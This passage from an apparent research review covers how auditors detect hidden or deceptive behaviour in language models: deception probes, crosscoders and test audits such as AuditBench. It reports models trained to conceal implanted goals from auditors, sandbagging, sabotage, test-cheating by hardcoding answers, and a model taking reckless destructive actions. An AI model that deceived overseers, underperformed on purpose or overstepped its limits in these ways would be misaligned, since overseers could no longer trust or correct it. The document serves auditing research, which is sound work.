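As with refusal directions, the examples need to be chosen carefully, because the probe can learn any difference between the two groups. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, started from 306 true statements. They put each statement after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, and cut its last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe used only the unfinished statement, which was identical in both versions. If it had also used the instruction, it could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

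A small example shows how to test a probe. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the honest training examples average (0.5, 2) and the deceptive ones (3.5, 2). The difference gives $w = (3, 0)$. The point halfway between the averages scores 6, which becomes the threshold. The auditor then scores ten held-out examples, which played no part in the training:

| Held-out examples | Scores | Number above 6 |
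|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1 |
| Five deceptive | 4, 7, 9, 10, 12 | 4 |

The probe classifies eight of the ten examples correctly, so its held-out accuracy is 80 per cent. It flags 80 per cent of the deceptive examples and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest ones. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the share of honest–deceptive pairs in which the deceptive example scores higher, here 22 of 25, or 0.88. Raising the threshold to 8.5 would remove the false alarm, but the probe would then flag only three of the five deceptive examples.

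False alarms are a bigger problem in deployment than in a balanced test, because deception is rare. If ten of a model's 10,000 answers were deceptive, a threshold of 6 would catch about eight of them but also flag about 2,000 honest answers.

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to give few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. Because these false-alarm rates are per turn, the chance of a false alarm is higher over a whole run. If errors on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would set off at least one alarm about a third of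 the time at the 2 per cent threshold ($1 - 0.98^{20}$).

### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

An auditor rarely has examples of the exact deception a model might attempt, so a probe has to work on data unlike its training set. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model lied in response to questions about insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report that hid the trading, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test.

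The activations did contain the missing information. Yoo and Skapars found small subspaces, of 8 to 15 dimensions on average, in which a probe trained on role-play scored 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. But they needed labelled examples of the new deception to find these subspaces. When a language model chose the dimensions without such examples, using descriptions of what activated them, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports that probes transfer better when restricted to a few dimensions that distinguish the roles a model can play.

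A probe can also rank answers in the wrong order. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training was not designed to defeat the probe. That is worse than chance, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. In a separate experiment, truth probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. A score near zero means that the probe separated the two groups but reversed their labels.

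Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about science and history without error. But all the lies came from one prompt template, so the probes may have learned to detect the template.

More varied training data seems to help probes a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens together. They tested it on agents secretly pursuing a side task. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on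 one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

Another test used a probe on two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. Although the transcripts had the same structure, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

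This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect a lie that a reader of the transcript could not. But the experimenters already knew which goal to ask about. Even for side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that general questions gave too many false positives in long episodes, so they asked directly about a "hidden side task" instead. An auditor who didn't already suspect a particular goal would probably do worse.

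Most of this work can carry over to a new pretraining run. The transcripts' labels depend on the text, not on the model that produced the activations, so an auditor can reuse the dataset and train a new probe on the new model. Some evidence suggests this would work for simple properties. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained probes for seven language properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, on models from ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes. At each size, the amount of information the probes could extract changed over training in a similar way in every run.

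### Top-down analysis and the case for circuits

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers should start from patterns across many neurons instead of building up from single neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the detail. They worry that such an explanation will miss the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

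They prefer representation engineering, which finds directions for properties such as honesty and adjusts them to change the model's behaviour. They also list methods that have disappointed. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

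Neurons and SAE features reproduce poorly, which supports part of this argument. But the objection about unusual cases applies at least as strongly to probes. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B uses about 4,000 weights to reduce the model's state to a single score, and probes' failures on unfamiliar deception are failures on unusual cases.

A probe also can't establish that the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues caution researchers to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best method for detecting a behaviour may not be the best for changing it. For deception, logistic regression gave the best detector, but adding the difference-of-averages direction to the residual stream changed behaviour more effectively. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the reverse was true. An auditor who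 wants to know what produces a behaviour still has to intervene on the model, and sometimes to trace a circuit.

Circuit research has also succeeded in identifying induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, so that after "Mrs Dalloway … Mrs" the model predicts "Dalloway". As Biderman and colleagues recount, these heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as the model gets better at learning from its prompt. Later work showed that this link is more complicated, because models rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised. But the basic mechanism has held up across many settings, which is evidence against the claim that circuit research has produced almost nothing.

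The two camps are closer than they seem. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances. Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8" is the wrong level for describing a mechanism if different neurons take part in different runs. The camps still disagree about whether circuits described by their function are stable enough to be worth studying. Induction circuits probably are. There is no comparable evidence for deception, and Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods can handle failures that behavioural tests miss.

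### Learning one dictionary for several models

Comparing models doesn't require a named property or labelled examples, as a probe does, but it does require a way to match their internals. An auditor can fit a rotation between two runs, which worked for refusal directions, and then score how similar the aligned activations are. The choice of score can change the result. For one family of models, Shi and colleagues found that correcting for chance agreement changed the trend in similarity with model size from 0.68 to −0.85.

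A crosscoder learns the matching and the features together. It is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two or more models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the standard version, which works as follows for models A and B:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, $h^A$ and $h^B$, at each token.
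2. Pass both vectors through an encoder, which produces a single list of feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero.
3. Give each feature $j$ two directions, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$, and use them to rebuild each model's activations (leaving out constant terms):

$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B$$

4. Adjust the encoder and the directions to minimise

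$$\lVert h^A - \hat{h}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat{h}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \right)$$

This is the standard SAE objective with a reconstruction error for each model and a penalty that covers both directions. Each direction is written in its own model's coordinate system, so the models don't need to share one.

The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature. If model B has no use for it, $d_j^B$ should shrink towards zero. A common score for this is

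$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert - \lVert d_j^B \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^A \rVert, \lVert d_j^B \rVert\right)}\right)$$

Equal lengths give 0.5, which marks a shared feature. Lengths of 2 and 0.1 give 0.975, which marks a feature specific to A.

The method extends to more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures each model's share of a feature's total length. With ten runs, a feature that all of them used equally would give each run a share of 0.1, while a feature present in only one run would give that run a share close to 1.

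### Shared features that look specific

The standard penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

The penalty can erase a weak feature from one model, which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a true length of 2 in a chat model but only 0.15 in its base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. For the base model, the crosscoder looks for the length $d$ that minimises

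$$(0.15 - d)^2 + 0.4d$$

Increasing $d$ from zero reduces the reconstruction error by less than it increases the penalty, so the best length is zero. The feature then scores exactly 1, the same score it would get if the base model lacked it.

The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into a copy for each model, a problem called latent decoupling. The penalty is the same for one feature with two directions as for two equally active features with one direction each, so training does not favor the shared version.

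To check for both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had classed as chat-only failed the check. The researchers largely solved the problem by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize a feature's length, and a duplicate feature takes up a place that another feature could use.

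They then added sets of features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of its answers, while the other half closed 6 per cent. Over full answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

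Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. Training favours shared features because they reduce the reconstruction error on both models, so crosscoders learn model-specific features late. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model. On artificial data with known features, this usually found more of the model-specific ones but also produced more false positives. They argue that this is a worthwhile trade-off for a safety audit.

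A crosscoder comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, though it was not set up to look for political content. Features reserved for one model are specific to it by construction, so the study also tested whether a separately fitted map could carry their effects into the other model.

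None of these studies compared several pretraining runs of one design, so it is still unclear how well a crosscoder would separate them.

### What repeated training costs

Comparing pretraining runs requires having more than one. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the model-training seed for their starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 graphics processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds:

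$$\frac{256 \times 50{,}000 \times 4.3}{3{,}600} \approx 15{,}300 \text{ A100-hours}$$

The ten runs therefore took about 153,000 A100-hours, and they were short by current standards, at 210 billion tokens each. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 700 times as much compute as one of these runs. That is roughly 11 million A100-hours, and few developers would repeat such a run ten times for an audit.

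Researchers without such budgets can use public collections of models, but these are small:

| Collection | Largest model | Pretraining runs per design | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 410 million parameters | 10, at each of five sizes | Public, with 154 checkpoints per run |
| DataDecide | 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 data recipes, at 14 sizes | Public |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Checkpoints not public, according to van der Wal and colleagues |

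The models for the comparison of refusal across 75 pretraining runs came from *DataDecide*, in which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained all three runs to completion only at 1 billion parameters. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the planned compute. An auditor who compared finished and unfinished runs could mistake an effect of training length for an effect of the seed.

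Benchmark scores cannot replace examining a model's components, because models with similar scores can give different answers. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 70.08 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with a standard deviation of only 0.12 percentage points. But on two multiple-choice tests, van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between runs of the same design, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

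### Confirming a mechanism across runs

Repeated training runs, even of small models, can help to test an explanation. Biderman and colleagues argue in their June 2026 position paper that a finding from one finished model may be an accident of that model or a by-product of the analysis. Their example is neurons that respond to only one class of input. Researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how networks work, but later studies found that they could harm performance and were left over from early training.

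One proposal is to study how a mechanism arises and check whether the behaviour it supposedly produces appears and disappears with it. In one study, researchers noticed that language models develop internal representations of syntax suddenly, shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. They then changed when the representations appeared, which confirmed that the representations led to the jump. Another team trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

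Comparing training runs is a good way for an auditor to check a general claim, such as that a certain type of head produces refusals. If the claim is true, refusal should weaken in runs where those heads are weak or absent, unless something else has taken over their role. Comparing checkpoints provides a similar test within one run, and requires no extra training if the developer has saved them.

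A fault can be dangerous even if it appears in only one training run. Suppose a feature raises the rate of unsafe answers by 30 percentage points in the model about to be released and has no effect in nine other runs. Its average effect over the ten runs is 3 points, which an auditor might ignore. A rule that kept only mechanisms found in most runs would discard it. Differences between runs are easy to overlook in practice. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports strikingly similar large-scale structure in small language models trained with different seeds, along with differences that nobody investigated closely.

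### Singling out a fault in one model

An auditor can find the fault with the same ten runs by comparing the deployed model with the other nine instead of averaging over all ten. In this example, the effect in the deployed model differs from the average of the other nine by 30 points. If effects in the nine typically varied by about 2 points, that difference would be far too large to be chance.

The auditor should leave the deployed model out when calculating the normal range. If it is one of ten values used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, it can never be more than

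$$\frac{10 - 1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.85$$

standard deviations from the mean, however serious the fault, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation.

van der Wal and colleagues used a simple comparison of this kind to find unusual training runs. For each model size and test, they looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten. They found two, both at 410 million parameters, and these were also the only runs in which the training error had suddenly spiked. Averaging the ten would have hidden both.

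Comparing features is harder because there are so many of them. The Llama–Qwen crosscoder had 131,072. If the deployed model were one of ten equally normal runs, it would have the highest value on about a tenth of the features, or 13,000, by chance. An auditor therefore has to look for unusually large differences, then ablate or strengthen those features to see whether they affect behaviour. Most of them will probably be harmless, since every run has idiosyncratic components.

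The right comparison also depends on where the fault came from:

| Deployed model compared with | Fault this could expose | Fault this would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other pretraining runs on the same data | One that arose by chance in this run | One that the data produces in every run |
| Its base model or an earlier checkpoint | One that appeared later in training | One that was already there |
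| A model trained on different data | One caused by this model's data | One that both models share |

If poisoned training data taught every run to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt said 2024, comparing those runs would not reveal this behavior. Llama and Qwen differ in both data and design, which is probably why comparing them revealed political features that a second run of Qwen would likely share.

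All these comparisons also depend on the text the auditor runs through the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. Here too, a feature for a rare trigger might never be active in the sample.

For a large model, the base model and earlier checkpoints are usually the most practical models to compare it with, because the developer already has them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes may be small. Other pretraining runs cost much more and are worth it mainly when the auditor suspects a fault that arose by chance during pretraining. Even then, smaller models can only suggest what to look for, because a fault peculiar to the deployed model won't appear in them.

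## Which methods have found hidden problems in test audits?

Researchers can test auditing methods by hiding a known problem in a model and asking an auditor to find it. So far, methods that vary the prompts have done better than methods that use the model's internals. However, the hidden problems may differ from those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

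For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour, using two ways to implant it and two ways to conceal it. They implanted it by training the model either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to conceal it. They trained half the models to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other half with KTO, a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Before this second round, the conversation-trained models confessed on about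 9 per cent of test prompts and the document-trained ones on 51 per cent. After KTO, the rates were about 1 and 2 per cent.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each target 16 times, so each overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

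Three of the tools change how the auditor prompts the target. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer, user sampling makes the target write the user's message, and text completion gives the target plain text to continue, without the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
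|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the residual stream, is one of five tools that use the target's internals. The others are a second kind of steering, SAE features, the logit lens (which turns activations from a middle layer into predicted tokens) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

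| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average change in success rate with the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. On the hardest targets, which learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. The benefits of scaffolding were also uneven. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 83 to 87 per cent of audits of document-trained models, probably because these models had learned their behaviour from plain text.

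Tools that use a model's internals had one of their better results on a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditing agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAE features, which included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. Scaffolded prefilling and text completion, which don't use the internals, each succeeded in 15. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these scores may overstate how well the tools work.

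Scaffolded user sampling helped with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, but no internal tool did. The sampling helped because the target models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried different affiliations and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions that had learned by imitation to conceal it.

### Accurate evidence and wrong guesses

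Tools often produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One set of targets cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating. Another set became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

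Other tools misled the agent. Under honesty steering, targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent hardly used some tools. For example, it never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow this gap.

The scoring also leaves out false alarms. Every target had a hidden behaviour, and auditors weren't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which an auditing model could answer that there was no hidden behaviour. Given transcripts from a Llama 70B model with nothing implanted, it correctly gave that answer only about half the time under two of the prompts. Most of the false alarms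 were vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model.

### The 2025 hidden-objective exercise

Internal tools had looked more useful in an earlier exercise at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model that grades answers during training, and to conceal this goal. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the goal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as one of several techniques the teams used, and reports that inspecting active features helped them identify the goal.

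People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents therefore repeated the exercise many times, using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Just four independent attempts would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.87^4$), so either the many agents tended to fail together or the pooling step often missed the right answer.

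Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. This seems to conflict with AuditBench's results, but the difference may come from the model being audited. Sheshadri and colleagues modelled their document training on this exercise, and internal tools clearly helped only on document-trained models. The agents' developers had also used the same game to improve the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

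### Blind audits that include innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that were sandbagging, or hiding some of their ability on tests, without wrongly flagging innocent ones. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, and gave two of the innocent models odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had to decide which of the five were sandbagging.

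In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it suspected all three innocent models and judged one of the two sandbaggers to be the only model fit for deployment. In the second phase, with up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Coin flips would get two and a half right on average, but with only five models they would get one or none right 19 per cent of the time.

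The probes would have led to somewhat better predictions than the blue team's. They correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as overusing double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most useful method. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

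An audit at Anthropic went much better against easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit, and added two models that were not saboteurs. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from some 700 starting instructions. Using these transcripts, a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

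The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the system averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

### Problems that nobody implanted

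Even if a tool reliably finds implanted behaviours, it may not find natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions of a quirk were about equally strong, but the tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when they were part of the model's normal preference training than when they were added afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another quirky model.

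*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that a test model's realism correlates with how easily auditors can examine it. How well a method finds one kind of implanted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well it will find another, and even weaker evidence of how well it will find faults that arise by accident.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested natural behaviours directly. For example, the parameter names in a short function called randomNum(max, min) misled Gemma-3-27B. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

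The researchers collected many such cases with an automated system that finds a surprising answer, edits the prompt and measures the effect. They asked a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether each edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the rate at which it occurred moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. The predictor had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions on either of the two main models tested.

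Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a quirk easy to notice because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the tools rarely connected it to the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause and its effect explicitly for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

This is a serious warning about tools that only read activations, but it doesn't cover all internal analysis. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because these come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. A circuit search that intervenes on the model might do better.

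### The targets come from very few base models

None of these audits compared separate pretraining runs of one design. The implanted behaviours all came from fine-tuning:

| Audit | Base of the models with hidden behaviours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 22 to 58% success, depending on the tool |
| Taylor and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 |
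| Treutlein and colleagues | One variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 5 models correct |
| Szablewski and colleagues | OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B | Varied widely with the training method |

Sheshadri and colleagues also released copies of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, but their main results come from Llama. Szablewski and colleagues trained one family of models with three different seeds for the order of the fine-tuning data, but all of them started from the same pretraining run.

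The audits therefore can't show whether internal tools miss more when the important components differ between training runs, only what an auditor can find in a single model. A shared base model probably helps the internal tools. AuditBench could use SAEs fitted to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on all 56 targets because every target was a fine-tune of that model. A new pretraining run would require new or realigned SAEs, but an auditor could use the prompting tools immediately because they work only with text.

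### Internal analysis of frontier models in 2026

Anthropic analyzes the internals of its own models mainly to investigate questions that the models' answers can't settle. Karvonen and colleagues cite the system cards (safety reports published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. The cards cover unspoken awareness of being tested, reasoning about the grader and negative emotions that the model didn't express. In the Mythos 5 card, from June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Internal analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

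These findings are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model is aware of. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the findings are hedged in the cards. Intervening on a model's activations is a better test than only reading them. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for representations of being tested, then suppressed them to see whether the model behaved differently.

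Outside assessors have also gained more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation organisation METR was given access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, though METR could publish only the parts they approved.

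In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the company that made the SAEs used in AuditBench. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. The team will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception.

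OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge.

When auditors get access matters as well as how much they get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late, because a company may already have used a dangerous model internally for some time. Access during training would also give an internal auditor earlier checkpoints for comparison.

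### Testing one hypothesis or understanding the whole model

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now favours work such as looking for awareness of being tested in one particular model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal, and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends more complex methods only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

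This approach suits audits of models whose important components differ between training runs. A hypothesis such as "this model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it" doesn't depend on any specific attention head or feature, so the auditor can test it again after a new pretraining run.

Critics worry about what the approach leaves out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that internal methods require more resources than prompting but have to beat it on the same scores. The research that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used.

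The critics have a point about where hypotheses come from, because a pragmatic test needs one and the AuditBench agent often failed to form one, even with good evidence. A fuller understanding of the model might suggest problems that nobody would think of from its answers, but there is little evidence of this so far. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's strange behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Stronger evidence would be a fault that nobody had implanted and that internal analysis revealed after extensive prompting had missed it.

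## How should a fixed audit budget be divided?

An auditor with a fixed number of hours can't explain every component of a large model, and so must choose which ones to study. Components that differ between training runs make this choice harder, because work on them is difficult to reuse. How much this matters depends on what the audit has to support.

### Which claims need evidence from several runs

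An auditor deciding whether a particular model is safe to release has reason to examine a head even if it appears in no other pretraining run, because it can do as much harm in that model as a head that appears in every run. The head's reproducibility does affect how much work it takes to audit and how much earlier findings help.

A claim about every model that a training recipe produces is different. "Models trained this way have a refusal direction that a monitor can track" could be true of one run and false of the next, so the auditor has to examine several. If a mechanism appears in all $n$ of them, the sampling bound from earlier, applied to runs instead of components, gives a 95 per cent lower limit on the share of the recipe's runs that have it:

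$$q_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 37 per cent with three runs and 74 per cent with ten. Reaching 95 per cent takes 59 runs, which would be too expensive for a large model.

Claims about a tool's reliability also require several runs. A search that finds the refusal heads in one model may have succeeded because that model was easy to search. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits from a single training run may be accidents. They would not accept a circuit in a model trained on disease data as an account of the disease until it had recurred in other runs. But a circuit that arose by accident in training is still part of that model, so it matters to someone auditing that model alone. The auditor has to rule out accidents of the analysis, by refitting the tool and redrawing the prompts on the same model.

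Developers also run many versions at once, including checkpoints, fine-tunes for particular customers and internal tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a correct finding about a flagship product misleads if people treat it as representative of the rest. A new system prompt, filter or tool can change the risk even when the checkpoint stays the same, so a claim about a model should also name its configuration.

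According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code relaxes a duty to publish safety summaries for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". A developer who supported that comparison with internal findings from another model would need to show that those findings hold in the new one.

### Three models and 480 hours

A small example shows how reproducibility affects a budget. All its numbers are assumptions.

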